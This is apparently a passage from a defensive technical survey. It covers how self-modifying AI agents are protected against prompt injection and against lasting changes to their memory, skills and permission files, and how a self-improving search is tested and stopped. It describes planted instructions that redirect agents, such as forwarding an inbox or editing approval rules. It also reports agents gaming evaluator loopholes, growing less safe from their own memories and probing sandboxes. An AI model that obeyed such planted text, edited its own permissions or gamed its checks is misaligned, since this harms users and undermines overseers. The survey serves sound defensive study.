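However, ordinary code can check what the agent does. When the model asks to send an email, the harness can refuse, whatever text led to the request. David C recommends such safeguards and says that while a model is processing text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person.

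### What an agent writes and later obeys

An agent may be able to change several kinds of text that affect its later work:

| Text | How it takes effect | A harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and memory | The harness shows the model entries that seem relevant to a task | "Invoices from this supplier need no approval" |
| Skill files, which explain how to do a type of task | The model reads them when such a task comes up | A recipe for releasing software that leaves out the tests |
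| System prompts and project instructions | The model reads them at the start of each session | A rule to leave failed tests out of reports |
| Permission settings | The harness applies them exactly | A rule that lets the agent send emails without asking |

Permission settings are much closer to code than the other texts are, because ordinary software interprets them. An agent that can edit them can remove the approval requirement for an action and then take that action.

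A lasting change is usually worse than a single wrong answer. Suppose an email assistant handles 50 messages a day, and one message leads it to save the line about invoices. That line could affect any of the 1,500 messages it handles over the next 30 days. The original message will probably no longer be in the model's context, so the line will look like something the user requested or the agent learned. The agent might also copy the line into a skill file, where it would remain even if the original note were deleted.

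### Ranking the sources of instructions

Developers can train a model to give some sources priority over others. The developer's instructions usually come first, then the user's, then anything a tool returns. If a user asks for a summary of a web page and the page tells the agent to email a file, the model should write only the summary. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) credits the first such training to Eric Wallace and colleagues, who trained GPT-3.5 in 2024 using three priority levels and made-up conflicts.

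This defence leaves the agent free to plan as it goes, but it relies on the model's learned tendency to follow the ranking. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which commercial models failed to follow it. A small, fixed set of ranks may also be inadequate for agents that draw on many sources. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes attaching a numbered priority to any stretch of text, even within one message, though the model still has to follow those priorities.

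Training a model to resist prompt injection can also worsen its judgement. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) compared Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version trained to resist such attacks. In one test, the user had authorised the agent only to read and summarise emails, but each email claimed that the assistant had permission to reply. Llama replied to 54.0% of the emails and SecAlign to 88.2%. In another test, neither model carried out the 4,300 planted instructions, but when asked to report suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8% of them and SecAlign only 54.6%. The comparison covers only two models, but it shows that a model trained to resist familiar attacks can still fail to recognise what the user has allowed.

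### Marking data in a separate channel

A developer can also tell the model which tokens are data. The simplest way is to put tags around them, but an attacker can imitate the tags because they are text. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a way to mark the data in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model converts tokens into before processing them. The same token gets a different embedding depending on whether it belongs to the instructions or the data, and an attacker can't produce that difference just by choosing other words.

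The model still processes both kinds of token together, so it can still act on the data. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* tested a related technique and found that it mainly changed how readily the model refused requests, not how accurately it resolved conflicts between them. Published results may also be too favourable, because *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with a fixed set of attacks often greatly overestimate how well defences work against attackers who adapt.

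An agent's own notes do not fit well in either the data channel or the instruction channel. If the harness marks them as data, the model may ignore useful lessons, but if it marks them as instructions, a planted note gains authority it should not have. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue more broadly that memory and skills are meant to instruct the agent, so a defence that strips out all such instructions would break the agent's normal work.

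### An email task in CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, builds on Willison's (2023) proposal in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* to divide the work between two models. A privileged model can use tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model without tools reads that text instead. CaMeL does not depend on a model's ability to resist planted instructions.

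Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. In simplified form, the plan could be:

```
message = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's address", message, type=Email)
send_email(to=address, subject="Reminder", body="We meet tomorrow")
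```

Suppose the email also contains planted text that gives a stranger's address as Bob's and tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox there. CaMeL handles the task as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, then writes the three lines. It has not seen the email, so the planted text can't affect the plan.
2. CaMeL's interpreter, which runs a restricted form of Python, fetches the email. It labels `message` with its source and with who may read it.
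3. The quarantined model looks for Bob's address. It can't forward the inbox because it has no tools, and the plan contains no such step. But the planted text may trick it into returning the stranger's address.
4. The interpreter stores the answer in `address` and labels it untrusted, because it came from `message`.
5. Before running the last line, the interpreter applies the policy for `send_email`, which requires a trusted recipient. If the user's policies already list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

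The fixed plan limits which actions the agent can take, and the labels limit which values those actions may use. In terms of self-modifying code, the plan is outside the region that untrusted text can change, and the interpreter and its policies are part of the trusted base.

Some risks remain. The privileged model wrote the body of this reminder, but if the user had asked for a summary of the email, planted text could have altered that summary. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out the same weakness in a plan that emails somebody's calendar to their boss. Willison also worries that users asked for approval too often will start to approve everything.

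### How much usefulness CaMeL gives up

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat, plus versions of these tasks with planted instructions. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a rival system that lets the agent keep choosing its next step, completed 59 and let four attacks through.

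Other tests give higher figures. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a completion rate of 67% from CaMeL's developers. In *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 49 of the 97 tasks (51%). Its policies blocked at least 17 tasks even though the test contained no attacks. In another 22, the plan failed to do what the user wanted, and the researchers expect better planning models to reduce that number.

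CaMeL also uses more tokens than an unprotected agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens for the median AgentDojo task.

CaMeL seems to reduce success rates less for stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on industrial tasks that a coordinating agent divides among four others. Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

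Part of the loss comes from having to plan before seeing any data. The privileged model needs the format of each tool's output in advance, so researchers had to add it to the tools' descriptions. *APEX* (2026) notes that this kind of isolation can't express a task whose plan depends on what the agent reads, such as "do the jobs on the list Anna sent me".

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a case in which one agent, CaMeL, got around this restriction and lost the protection. With CaMeL's policies switched off, the user asked it to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The privileged model wrote a loop that read each instruction and called the matching tool. The plan was still fixed, but it acted as an interpreter, so whoever wrote the file could choose the agent's actions. In another group of tests without policies, 138 of 141 attacks succeeded against one model. With the policies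 on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. The paper also reports that a rival design, Randori, achieved nearly perfect security while remaining about as useful as an unprotected agent.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect in this way because they normally look at the screen before each action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model prepare branches for situations that might arise, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The plans contained an average of 41 tool calls, compared with about five for AgentDojo, and the agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add a new action but could make the agent follow the wrong branch of its plan by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice.

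### When untrusted text loses its label

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes text to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a coworker a summary of job applications. The database contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent included this instruction in the summary, which it passed to a messaging agent as part of a request. The messaging agent's privileged model treated the whole request as trusted, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

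The researchers then had the coordinating agent send its instruction in one field and any untrusted values in another, which is hidden from the receiving agent's privileged model. In tests based on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never once the separate fields were added. On the industrial tasks, the separate fields lowered the average success rate by a further 3.2 percentage points.

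A single agent could have the same problem across sessions. If it saves a summary of an email and a later session loads that summary as trusted notes, text planted in the email reaches the privileged model without its label. Memory would therefore have to store the label with the text.

Another design removes risky tools instead of restricting what the agent may do with them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that it is enough to permanently remove the tools an injection could misuse as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. A proof checker confirmed the result. The paper states exceptions to the guarantee, including planners that are untrusted and tools whose replies depend on the call the agent makes.

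Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that separating instructions from data does not solve the whole problem. An email may say that a department head has approved a refund. It contains no hidden order, and the right action depends on whether the claim is true. An agent that trusts all such claims will pay out on false ones, but it can't ignore them all without refusing legitimate refunds. They argue informally that no fixed policy can avoid both errors. This is persuasive when the agent has only the email, but often the agent could check the approval in a separate system that the sender can't edit.

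### Protecting settings and instruction files

Coding agents have a more immediate problem, because the project folder they work in may contain their own settings. According to OpenAI's documentation from early 2026, its Codex agent could normally edit a project but not the `.codex` folder, which holds the agent's settings, or the `.git` folder, which holds the project's history. The operating system enforced this limit on the commands that Codex ran. Similarly, Anthropic's documentation from the same period says Claude Code normally asked the user before changing most files in its `.claude` settings folder. An organisation could also install settings that users and projects could not override.

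These rules protected permission settings better than text the model reads. Claude Code made an exception for the folder that holds skills, because the agent often writes them as part of its work. The agents could also edit their main instruction files, `AGENTS.md` for Codex and `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code, like any other project file. A team that wants a firmer boundary can make those files read-only and have a person review each change.

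### Agents that became less safe with experience

An agent's memory can cause harm even if nobody attacks it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent work through ordinary software problems three times and save the strategies it learned. They tested how it responded to requests for harmful code with and without those memories. Without them, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests, and 0.6% produced harmful code. With them, and with the same underlying model, it refused 54.4%, and 20.6% produced harmful code.

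In a simulated customer-service job, a different agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds and then suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It apparently concluded that refunds lead to good ratings and began to act on that rule.

The researchers also wrote 40 sets of memories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each set, a shortcut had earned good feedback before but would harm someone in the new case. Seven models given these memories took an unsafe action in 71.8% of cases on average, and in none without them. Because the researchers designed the memories to be misleading, these figures do not measure how often the problem would arise in normal use. *MemEvoBench* (2026) also found that removing an agent's accumulated memory substantially reduced unsafe behaviour.

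An agent can act unsafely when it reuses tools it wrote for itself. Shao and colleagues first gave agents a harmless task for which they could write a tool, such as unpacking an archive. They then gave the agents a similar task in which security mattered, for example because a stranger might have tampered with the archive. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of these second tasks. Sometimes the tool was faulty, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. The agents also judged other people's code poorly. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular public projects, even the most cautious model refused to make tools from just 7.3% of the projects.

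Simple warnings helped, but not enough. Telling that model to assess each project's safety raised its refusals to 69.0%. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions raised its refusals of harmful requests from 54.4% to 66.9%. With no memories at all, it had refused 99.4%.

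## Testing the limits and undoing bad changes

A limit can seem sound in design and still fail in use, as the eBPF verifier did when it miscalculated the ranges of numbers. People who depend on a limit should therefore try to break it first, and they need a way to restore an earlier version when a bad change gets through.

### Attempting what the limit forbids

The most direct test is to attempt a forbidden write and confirm that it fails. Cook added such a test for the kernel's own code to *lkdtm*, a Linux module that crashes the kernel on purpose. The test tries to copy `do_nothing`, a function that only returns, over its neighbour `do_overwritten`, which prints a message saying it wasn't overwritten. It then clears old instructions from the cache and calls `do_overwritten`.

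If the page is read-only, the processor blocks the copy and the test ends with a fault. If the copy succeeds, the call returns without printing anything. Without the cache step, the processor might run the old instructions and print the reassuring message even though the overwrite worked.

A write can also fail for a reason unrelated to the limit, such as a mistyped file name. To help rule out other causes of failure, another Linux kernel test first runs a harmless function in its normal place, which is allowed. It then tries to run a copy from an ordinary program's memory and prints "FAIL" if the copy runs. Such tests can kill the process that starts them, so the Linux kernel documentation shows how to start them from a disposable process.

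The shop's pricing agent needs the same pair of tests. A tester working inside the agent's sandbox, with the agent's permissions, would save a change to the pricing code, which should succeed, and then try to change the evaluator, which should fail. The tester should also try to interfere with the evaluator indirectly by swapping its file for another with the same name, replacing the scoring function in memory, and deleting the past sales that the evaluator reads. An error message doesn't prove that a file is intact, so the tester should check the file from outside the sandbox after each attempt.

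### Finding memory that was written and run

An option in the Linux kernel's *x86/mm* code checks memory when the computer starts and reports how many pages are both writable and executable. It misses pages that become both after startup. It also can't find code that a program wrote and then ran without breaking W^X. Finding such code requires a record of what happened to each piece of memory.

angr, a tool for analysing machine code, can produce this record. It simulates a program, marks every address range that the program writes to or executes, and reports any range with both marks. If a JIT compiler wrote the six-byte function that returns 42 and then called it, angr would flag those six bytes. The order doesn't matter, so angr also flags memory that held code first and data later. It does not know which changes are allowed, so the tester has to compare the flagged ranges with the permitted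 region.

A clean result proves little, because the simulation covers only part of what the program could do. It runs for 100 rounds of three steps each and keeps at most ten randomly chosen paths after each round. If the address of a write depends on unknown input, angr records just one of the possible addresses.

DIOTA, the debugging framework that Maebe and De Bosschere extended in 2003, detects changes in a program as it really runs. It copies the program's code to another area, adds its own instructions and runs the copy. When the program changes the original code, DIOTA has to update the copy before the changed part runs. It uses page permissions to notice the change:

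1. DIOTA makes a page read-only once it has copied code from it.
2. If the program writes to that page, the processor raises a fault, which DIOTA catches.
3. DIOTA saves the page's contents, makes the page writable and lets the program continue.
4. Later, DIOTA compares the page with the saved contents and updates its copy of any code that changed.

The delay before step 4 gives the program time to finish its change. On processors where programs must clear old instructions themselves, DIOTA can compare the page when they do so. On x86 it has to estimate when the change is finished, for example by comparing the page when the thread that wrote to it returns from a function. This always worked with the Java system that Maebe and De Bosschere tested, but they warn that it is not guaranteed to work with other programs.

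Eight Java benchmarks ran between 2.4 and 22.6 times slower under DIOTA. Most of the delay came from looking up addresses in the copied code, which took about nine times as long as the faults and comparisons. A monitor that only detected changes could therefore be much faster. To limit where code may change, it could check the address at step 2 and end the program if the write fell outside the permitted region.

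### Checking the files and the acceptance check

A tester can detect changes to files by comparing their fingerprints. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint, and changing a single character almost certainly changes the fingerprint. A program outside the sandbox should record the fingerprint of every protected file before a run and compare it afterwards. It should also look for new files. If an agent adds `json.py` to a Python script's folder, the script may load it instead of Python's own `json` library, even though every original file still matches its fingerprint.

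Fingerprints can't reveal a file that an agent changed and restored during the run, or a function that it replaced only in memory. The forbidden-write tests have to cover those cases.

The acceptance check needs its own tests, with candidates whose correct result is already known:

| Candidate | Correct result |
|---|---|
| `price * ;` | Reject, because it does not parse |
| An endless loop | Stop it at the time limit and reject it |
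| An empty file | Reject |
| A program that prints "all tests passed" and exits | Reject |
| A program that contains the expected answers and calculates nothing | Reject |
| The current working version | Accept |

The last row matters because a broken check that rejects everything would pass all the other tests.

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports an audit that found 28 defects in the checks for a set of programming tasks. Twenty-four rejected correct work and two passed incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the AI model. In a task that asked for a fluid flow simulator, the check gave full marks to a 134-line program that did no simulation. The program used formulas printed in the task's specification and set one of the error measurements to zero.

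### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a tester makes 300 forbidden writes and the boundary blocks all of them. If the boundary failed 1% of the time, the chance of it blocking all 300 would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 4.9%. The result therefore rules out failure rates above about 1% at the 95% confidence level, but not lower ones. At that level, *n* attempts without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

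*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the same rule for drug trials in which no patient suffered harm, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. Likewise, a tester who would not notice a successful write learns nothing from 300 attempts in which none was seen.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and represent what the system will do in use. A page permission normally blocks the same write every time, so repeating one write 300 times counts as a single test. The failure rate here is the share of different attempts that get through.

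Small error rates matter more when a system tries many changes. If an acceptance check wrongly passes 0.1% of bad candidates, it lets through about 10 in every 10,000. How much harm this does depends on how many good candidates there are. The table assumes that the check accepts all of them:

| Good candidates in 10,000 | Bad candidates accepted | Share of accepted candidates that are bad |
|---|---|---|
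| 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a similar pattern with models that are now old. Among programs that had passed the standard tests for short coding problems, those from weaker models failed larger sets of hidden tests more often. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirmed the link between a model's accuracy and its rate of false passes on three coding benchmarks.

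Trying again until a program passes produces more passing programs, but each is as likely to be wrong as before. Problems that need many attempts also tend to be harder, so their passing programs are wrong more often. Stroebl and colleagues found that when each wrong program carries a penalty, the best number of attempts is often below ten, even if the attempts themselves are free.

### Why a search finds the errors

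Random tests estimate how common an error is among all candidates. A search keeps the highest-scoring candidates, so an error that raises the score tends to be more common among those it keeps.

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 triggers a fault that gives it a score of 100, while the others score at most 80. A tester who tries 300 random candidates has a 74% chance of missing the fault. A search that tries 5,000 has a 99.3% chance of finding it, and will then choose a candidate that triggers it as the best. A search that builds on its best results may find the fault sooner, because a candidate that exploits part of it can lead to one that exploits all of it.

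When Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, the system sometimes exploited loopholes in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. One kind of loophole arose when a condition had to hold everywhere but the evaluator checked it only at certain points. For example, if a curve must stay above zero but the evaluator checks only 1,000 points, the search can find a curve that dips below zero between them.

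Tests that the search has never used give a fairer measure. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) simulated a system that adjusts a program for calculating areas under curves. Each run proposed 40 changes and compared each with the current version on eight test problems. When the system adopted every change that looked better, 76.5% of 2,000 runs adopted at least one that was no improvement. When promising changes also had to pass a larger test on fresh samples, none of the 2,000 runs adopted such a change, though the true rate could still be as high as about 0.19%. With the larger test, the final program solved 77.7% of the problems instead of 75.8%, but the system needed about nine times as many comparisons. In another setting, the small test made no mistakes, so the larger one only added extra testing.

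Even a good confirmation test can fail if the system uses it often enough. If each useless change has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 40 will pass is 87%. Wu and colleagues therefore spread one 5% allowance over all the tests. The *k*th test may wrongly pass a change with a probability of at most

0.05 / (*k* × (*k* + 1))

This gives 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third, and the sum never exceeds 5% however many tests follow. Failed and interrupted tests count too, so restarting the system must not reset *k*.

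The stricter limits also reject useful changes. In four further simulations, when all tests shared one allowance, 0.15% to 0.20% of runs adopted a change that was no improvement, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% when each test had its own 5% allowance. But the shared allowance led to a lower final score in all four. Most of the mistakes it prevented were changes that made no difference, so it avoided little damage.

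Wu and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier. The first change raised accuracy by 11.7 percentage points on the images used to choose it and by 11.9 points on fresh samples, so the system adopted it. The next gained 0.4 points on the images used to choose it but lost 0.02 points on fresh samples, and the system kept the previous version.

### Getting back to a good version

Some bad changes will pass every test, so the system should keep each accepted version and record which earlier version it came from. Suppose someone finds a fault that first appeared in version 7 of the shop's pricing code. Versions 8 and 9 descend from version 7, but the search built version 10 from version 6. From the record, the shop can tell that 8 and 9 probably contain the fault and that 10 probably doesn't. Without the record, it would have to distrust every version after 6. Wu and colleagues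 used fingerprints to confirm that their second round of training started from the version accepted in the first.

A stored version must include everything that affects behaviour, such as settings, libraries, prompts and the agent's notes. If the shop restores old code but leaves a harmful note in the agent's memory, the agent may make the same bad change again. The old code may also be unable to read data that the new version saved in another format. Before each release, the shop should therefore practise going back by installing the new version, letting it process some orders, restoring the old one and running the tests again. The program that restores versions should be kept outside the region where code may change.

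A staged release limits how much there is to undo. Suppose the shop handles 100,000 orders a day and a new version charges the wrong price on one order in 1,000. If the shop first gives this version 1% of its orders, the version will handle 3,000 in three days. On average it will charge three customers the wrong price, with a 95% chance of at least one error. A full release would affect about 300 customers in the same time. The shop benefits only if somebody checks the prices before the next stage.

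Wu and colleagues point out that restoring an earlier version can't recover the computing time already used or the opportunities the search would have had on another path. Effects outside the sandbox are harder to reverse. For example, a shop can refund a payment but can't take back an email that a customer has read. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, with minimal impact in the cases found so far. Tests should therefore use imitation websites and payment systems. In real use, a separate program can hold outgoing messages and payments for a while so that a person can cancel them.

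### When to stop a run

The people in charge should decide before a run which signs will end it, because a rising score makes it tempting to explain them away. These signs justify stopping at once:

- A protected file's fingerprint changes, or part of the log is missing.
- A forbidden write succeeds, or code runs from memory where no code should be.
- The system gains unexpected internet access or keeps probing the sandbox.
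- A score is impossibly good, such as a program that finishes before it could have read its input.
- The score used in the search keeps rising while the score on hidden tests falls.
- The system can't restore the previous version.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic rule of this kind. A classifier looks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly obtain internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched the records of recent evaluations and found no model that had broken through its sandbox tools to reach outside resources. However, some models had exploited mistakes in how people set up the sandbox.

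A program outside the permitted region should stop the system. It should save the logs, the candidate and the contents of memory before anyone restores an older version, since restoring may erase evidence of what went wrong. A person should then find the cause before the system restarts, because if the evaluator still has the same fault, the search will probably find it again.

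## Whether fixed limits prevent open-ended invention

Every limit described so far keeps something fixed, such as a compiler, an evaluator or the boundary of a sandbox. Some artificial life researchers want open-ended systems, which keep producing new things instead of settling into a final state, and argue that fixed parts eventually stop a system from doing this. Whether a limit has this effect depends on what counts as new and on what the limit fixes.

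### Three kinds of novelty

Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, judge novelty against a model, which is a description of the system, and a meta-model, which is the set of concepts from which people build such descriptions. They compare a meta-model to the key of a map. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, adapts their scheme and names three kinds of novelty:

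| Kind | What has to change | Example from biology | Example in the forest-fire model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Nothing in the current model | A species with more vertebrae | Trees catch fire more easily |
| Expansive | The model | A chemical that no earlier metabolism used | Trees gain a fourth state, "wet" |
| Transformational | The concepts from which models are built | Winged flight | Groups of trees begin to compete and reproduce as single units |

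Christen's unmodifiable layer is a meta-model written into software. The program could add the "wet" state, but its code would always consist of entities, neighbours and rules for updating them.

Banzhaf and colleagues do not count exploratory novelty as open-ended, because even a car changes its speed and fuel level without becoming a different kind of machine. Taylor counts it, because a space of fixed size can be too large for evolution to visit every useful point within the lifetime of the universe.

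Banzhaf and colleagues call a system theoretically open-ended if it can produce novelty forever, and effectively open-ended if it still has room to produce more. They conjecture that no finite system built from discrete parts can be theoretically open-ended. A real computer has finite memory, so a program on it must eventually run out of new states, whether or not it is allowed to rewrite itself. The practical question is whether limits on where code may change or when data may run make it run out much sooner.

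### Novelty that an observer can learn from

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness through an observer who watches a system's outputs and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting output *T* after seeing the first *t* outputs, and let E mean the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

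- **Novelty:** however far ahead the observer looks, a less predictable output comes later. For every *T* after *t*, there is a later *T*′ with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].
- **Learnability:** seeing more outputs improves the predictions. If *t*′ is later than *t* but earlier than *T*, then E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

Suppose someone has seen 10 programs from a search, and they expect an error of 5 when predicting program 20 and 8 when predicting program 30. The later program is harder to predict, as novelty requires. If their expected error for program 20 falls to 3 after they have seen 15 programs, they are also learning.

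Random static on a television fails the test for novelty because nothing about it is new once the observer has learned its distribution. If the television instead keeps switching to unrelated channels, it fails the test for learnability because the observer can't use earlier channels to predict the next one.

By this definition, a system can be open-ended under fixed rules. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level. The rules of Go never changed, but AlphaGo kept finding strategies that surprised expert players, who improved by studying them. However, it could not discover anything outside Go. Another system, AdA, learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, and its novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety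 of tasks and the size of AdA's neural network.

### Why hard-coded parts may hold a system back

Taylor divides evolution into three processes: producing an organism from its genes, evaluating it, and reproducing it with variation. In most artificial systems, a programmer writes at least some of these processes as fixed code outside the organisms. If the programmer adds code that adjusts a process, the process can change only in the ways that code allows. For example, if fixed code copies programs with an adjustable error rate, evolution can tune the rate but cannot invent a way to combine two parents. It might invent one if the programs contained their own copying code.

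A fixed evaluation can also end the search, because once every organism has reached the best available score, nothing favours further change. Taylor therefore looks for ways organisms can alter the conditions under which they are evaluated, for instance by competing with one another or reshaping their surroundings.

However, Taylor finds that making all three processes changeable only helps a system continue exploring the possibilities it already has. Expansive and transformational novelty depend on the organisms' building blocks and the laws of their world. A program that is allowed to rewrite everything about its own reproduction could still lack the materials to produce anything of a new kind.

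Banzhaf and colleagues call hard-coded features "shortcuts", because a programmer writes in something that might otherwise have emerged. Each shortcut rules out some kinds of novelty but leaves others possible. For example, if the code defines what an organism is, the simulation can't show organisms emerging from smaller parts, but groups of organisms may still form a new kind of unit.

Removing every shortcut is impractical. If each unit consists of 100 smaller units, something four levels above the simplest parts contains 100<sup>4</sup>, or 100 million, of those parts. Banzhaf and colleagues believe that every artificial-life simulator so far has used shortcuts. They ask designers to choose shortcuts deliberately, so that these do not exclude the kind of novelty under study.

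### Rules that depend on the current state

In *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016) tested rules that change in very small systems called elementary cellular automata. Each system is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its old value and those of its two neighbours. These three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule gives a new value for each pattern, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible rules.

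A row of *w* cells has 2<sup>*w*</sup> possible states, so under a fixed rule it must start repeating within 2<sup>*w*</sup> steps. Adams and colleagues divide a system into an organism and its environment. They count the organism as open-ended if its states or rules go longer than 2<sup>*w*</sup> steps without repeating and no single fixed rule could have produced its sequence of states.

In the main version, the organism's rule depends on both the organism and the environment. Suppose the organism has four cells and follows rule 30, which is 00011110 in binary. Each digit corresponds to a three-cell pattern, and the system flips the digit if that pattern occurs in the organism and is at least as common there as in the environment. If this is true only of the pattern 101, the third digit flips and the rule becomes 00111110, or rule 62.

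The other versions let the environment alone set the rule, or flip its digits at random. The table shows the share of sampled runs that were open-ended:

| Cells in the organism | Fixed rule | Rule depends on organism and environment of equal size | Same, with an environment 2.5 times as large | Environment alone sets the rule | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0.02% | 28.14% | 42.47% | 7.42% |
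| 5 | 0% | 3.41% | 8.64% | 10.43% | 2.76% |
| 7 | 0% | 1.06% | 5.34% | 0.70% | 0.0005% |

State-dependent rules held up best as the organism grew, though they did not perform best at every size. They also needed a large enough environment. When it was half the organism's size, no sampled run was open-ended.

The definition excludes fixed rules from the start, so the zeros for fixed rules are not an experimental finding. The environment's rule is fixed, and so is the procedure that changes the organism's rule. An organism and environment of seven cells each, plus the organism's current rule, therefore form a fixed system with 2<sup>7</sup> × 2<sup>7</sup> × 2<sup>8</sup> states, which must repeat within about 4.2 million steps. *The Effects of Interaction Functions Between Two Cellular Automata* (2020) uses similar definitions and notes that an open-ended part can belong to a larger system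 that is not open-ended.

A program with a permitted region surrounded by fixed code has the same structure. The region corresponds to the organism, and the fixed code corresponds to the procedure that changes the rule. The experiment therefore supports letting some rules change, but it gives no reason to make everything changeable. Its results for small environments suggest that cutting a program off from outside information could matter more than fixing its outer code.

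### What undecidability rules out

*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) proves a limit on how complexity can grow in deterministic, computable systems with infinitely many possible states. The paper's strong form of open-endedness requires complexity to keep rising without falling significantly.

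They measure complexity in three ways, all of which give random data a low score. One measure, sophistication, splits the shortest description of the data into a structured part and a random part, and counts only the structured part. A thousand coin tosses take about a thousand bits to describe, but almost all of those bits are random, so the tosses have low sophistication.

Suppose an algorithm could calculate when the system will adapt to its environment for the *i*th time. We could then describe the system at that moment using only its rules, the algorithm and the number *i*. Many values of *i* have no pattern and add almost no structure to the description. For these values, the structured part is hardly longer than the rules and the algorithm combined, however long the system runs. The complexity of the adapted states therefore keeps falling back to a low level, which contradicts strong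 open-endedness. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can calculate more than a limited number of these times in a strongly open-ended system.

The theorem is compatible with a fixed boundary, since it already assumes that the system follows one unchanging rule. It rules out a complete forecast of the system's adaptations. A check that examines each proposed change as it arises, such as the checks on machine code described earlier, doesn't need that forecast. But a rule that allowed only changes whose entire future usefulness could be predicted would conflict with strong open-endedness.

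The theorem also does not apply directly to real computers, which have finitely many states. The one strongly open-ended system that Hernández-Orozco and colleagues describe is uncomputable, so it does not show that an ordinary program could be strongly open-ended.

### How a fixed core can support invention

A small fixed core can run any program if it has enough memory. This weakens the argument that hard-coded mechanisms change only in hard-coded ways, because one of those ways may be to run whatever code the system has written. Consider this line, in which `run_program` gives the text in `mutator` to an interpreter along with the parent's code:

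```
child = run_program(mutator, parent)
```

The text in `mutator` can change even though the line never does. That text might delete a word, combine the parent with a stored program, or use a method nobody has thought of. So a designer can keep the interpreter fixed and still let the method of variation evolve.

Abramsky and colleagues point out that living systems change the rules that govern them, while the laws of physics stay the same on any timescale that matters to us. They want algorithms that, unlike current ones, also change the rules by which their rules change. A fixed core does not prevent this if all those rules are code that the system may edit.

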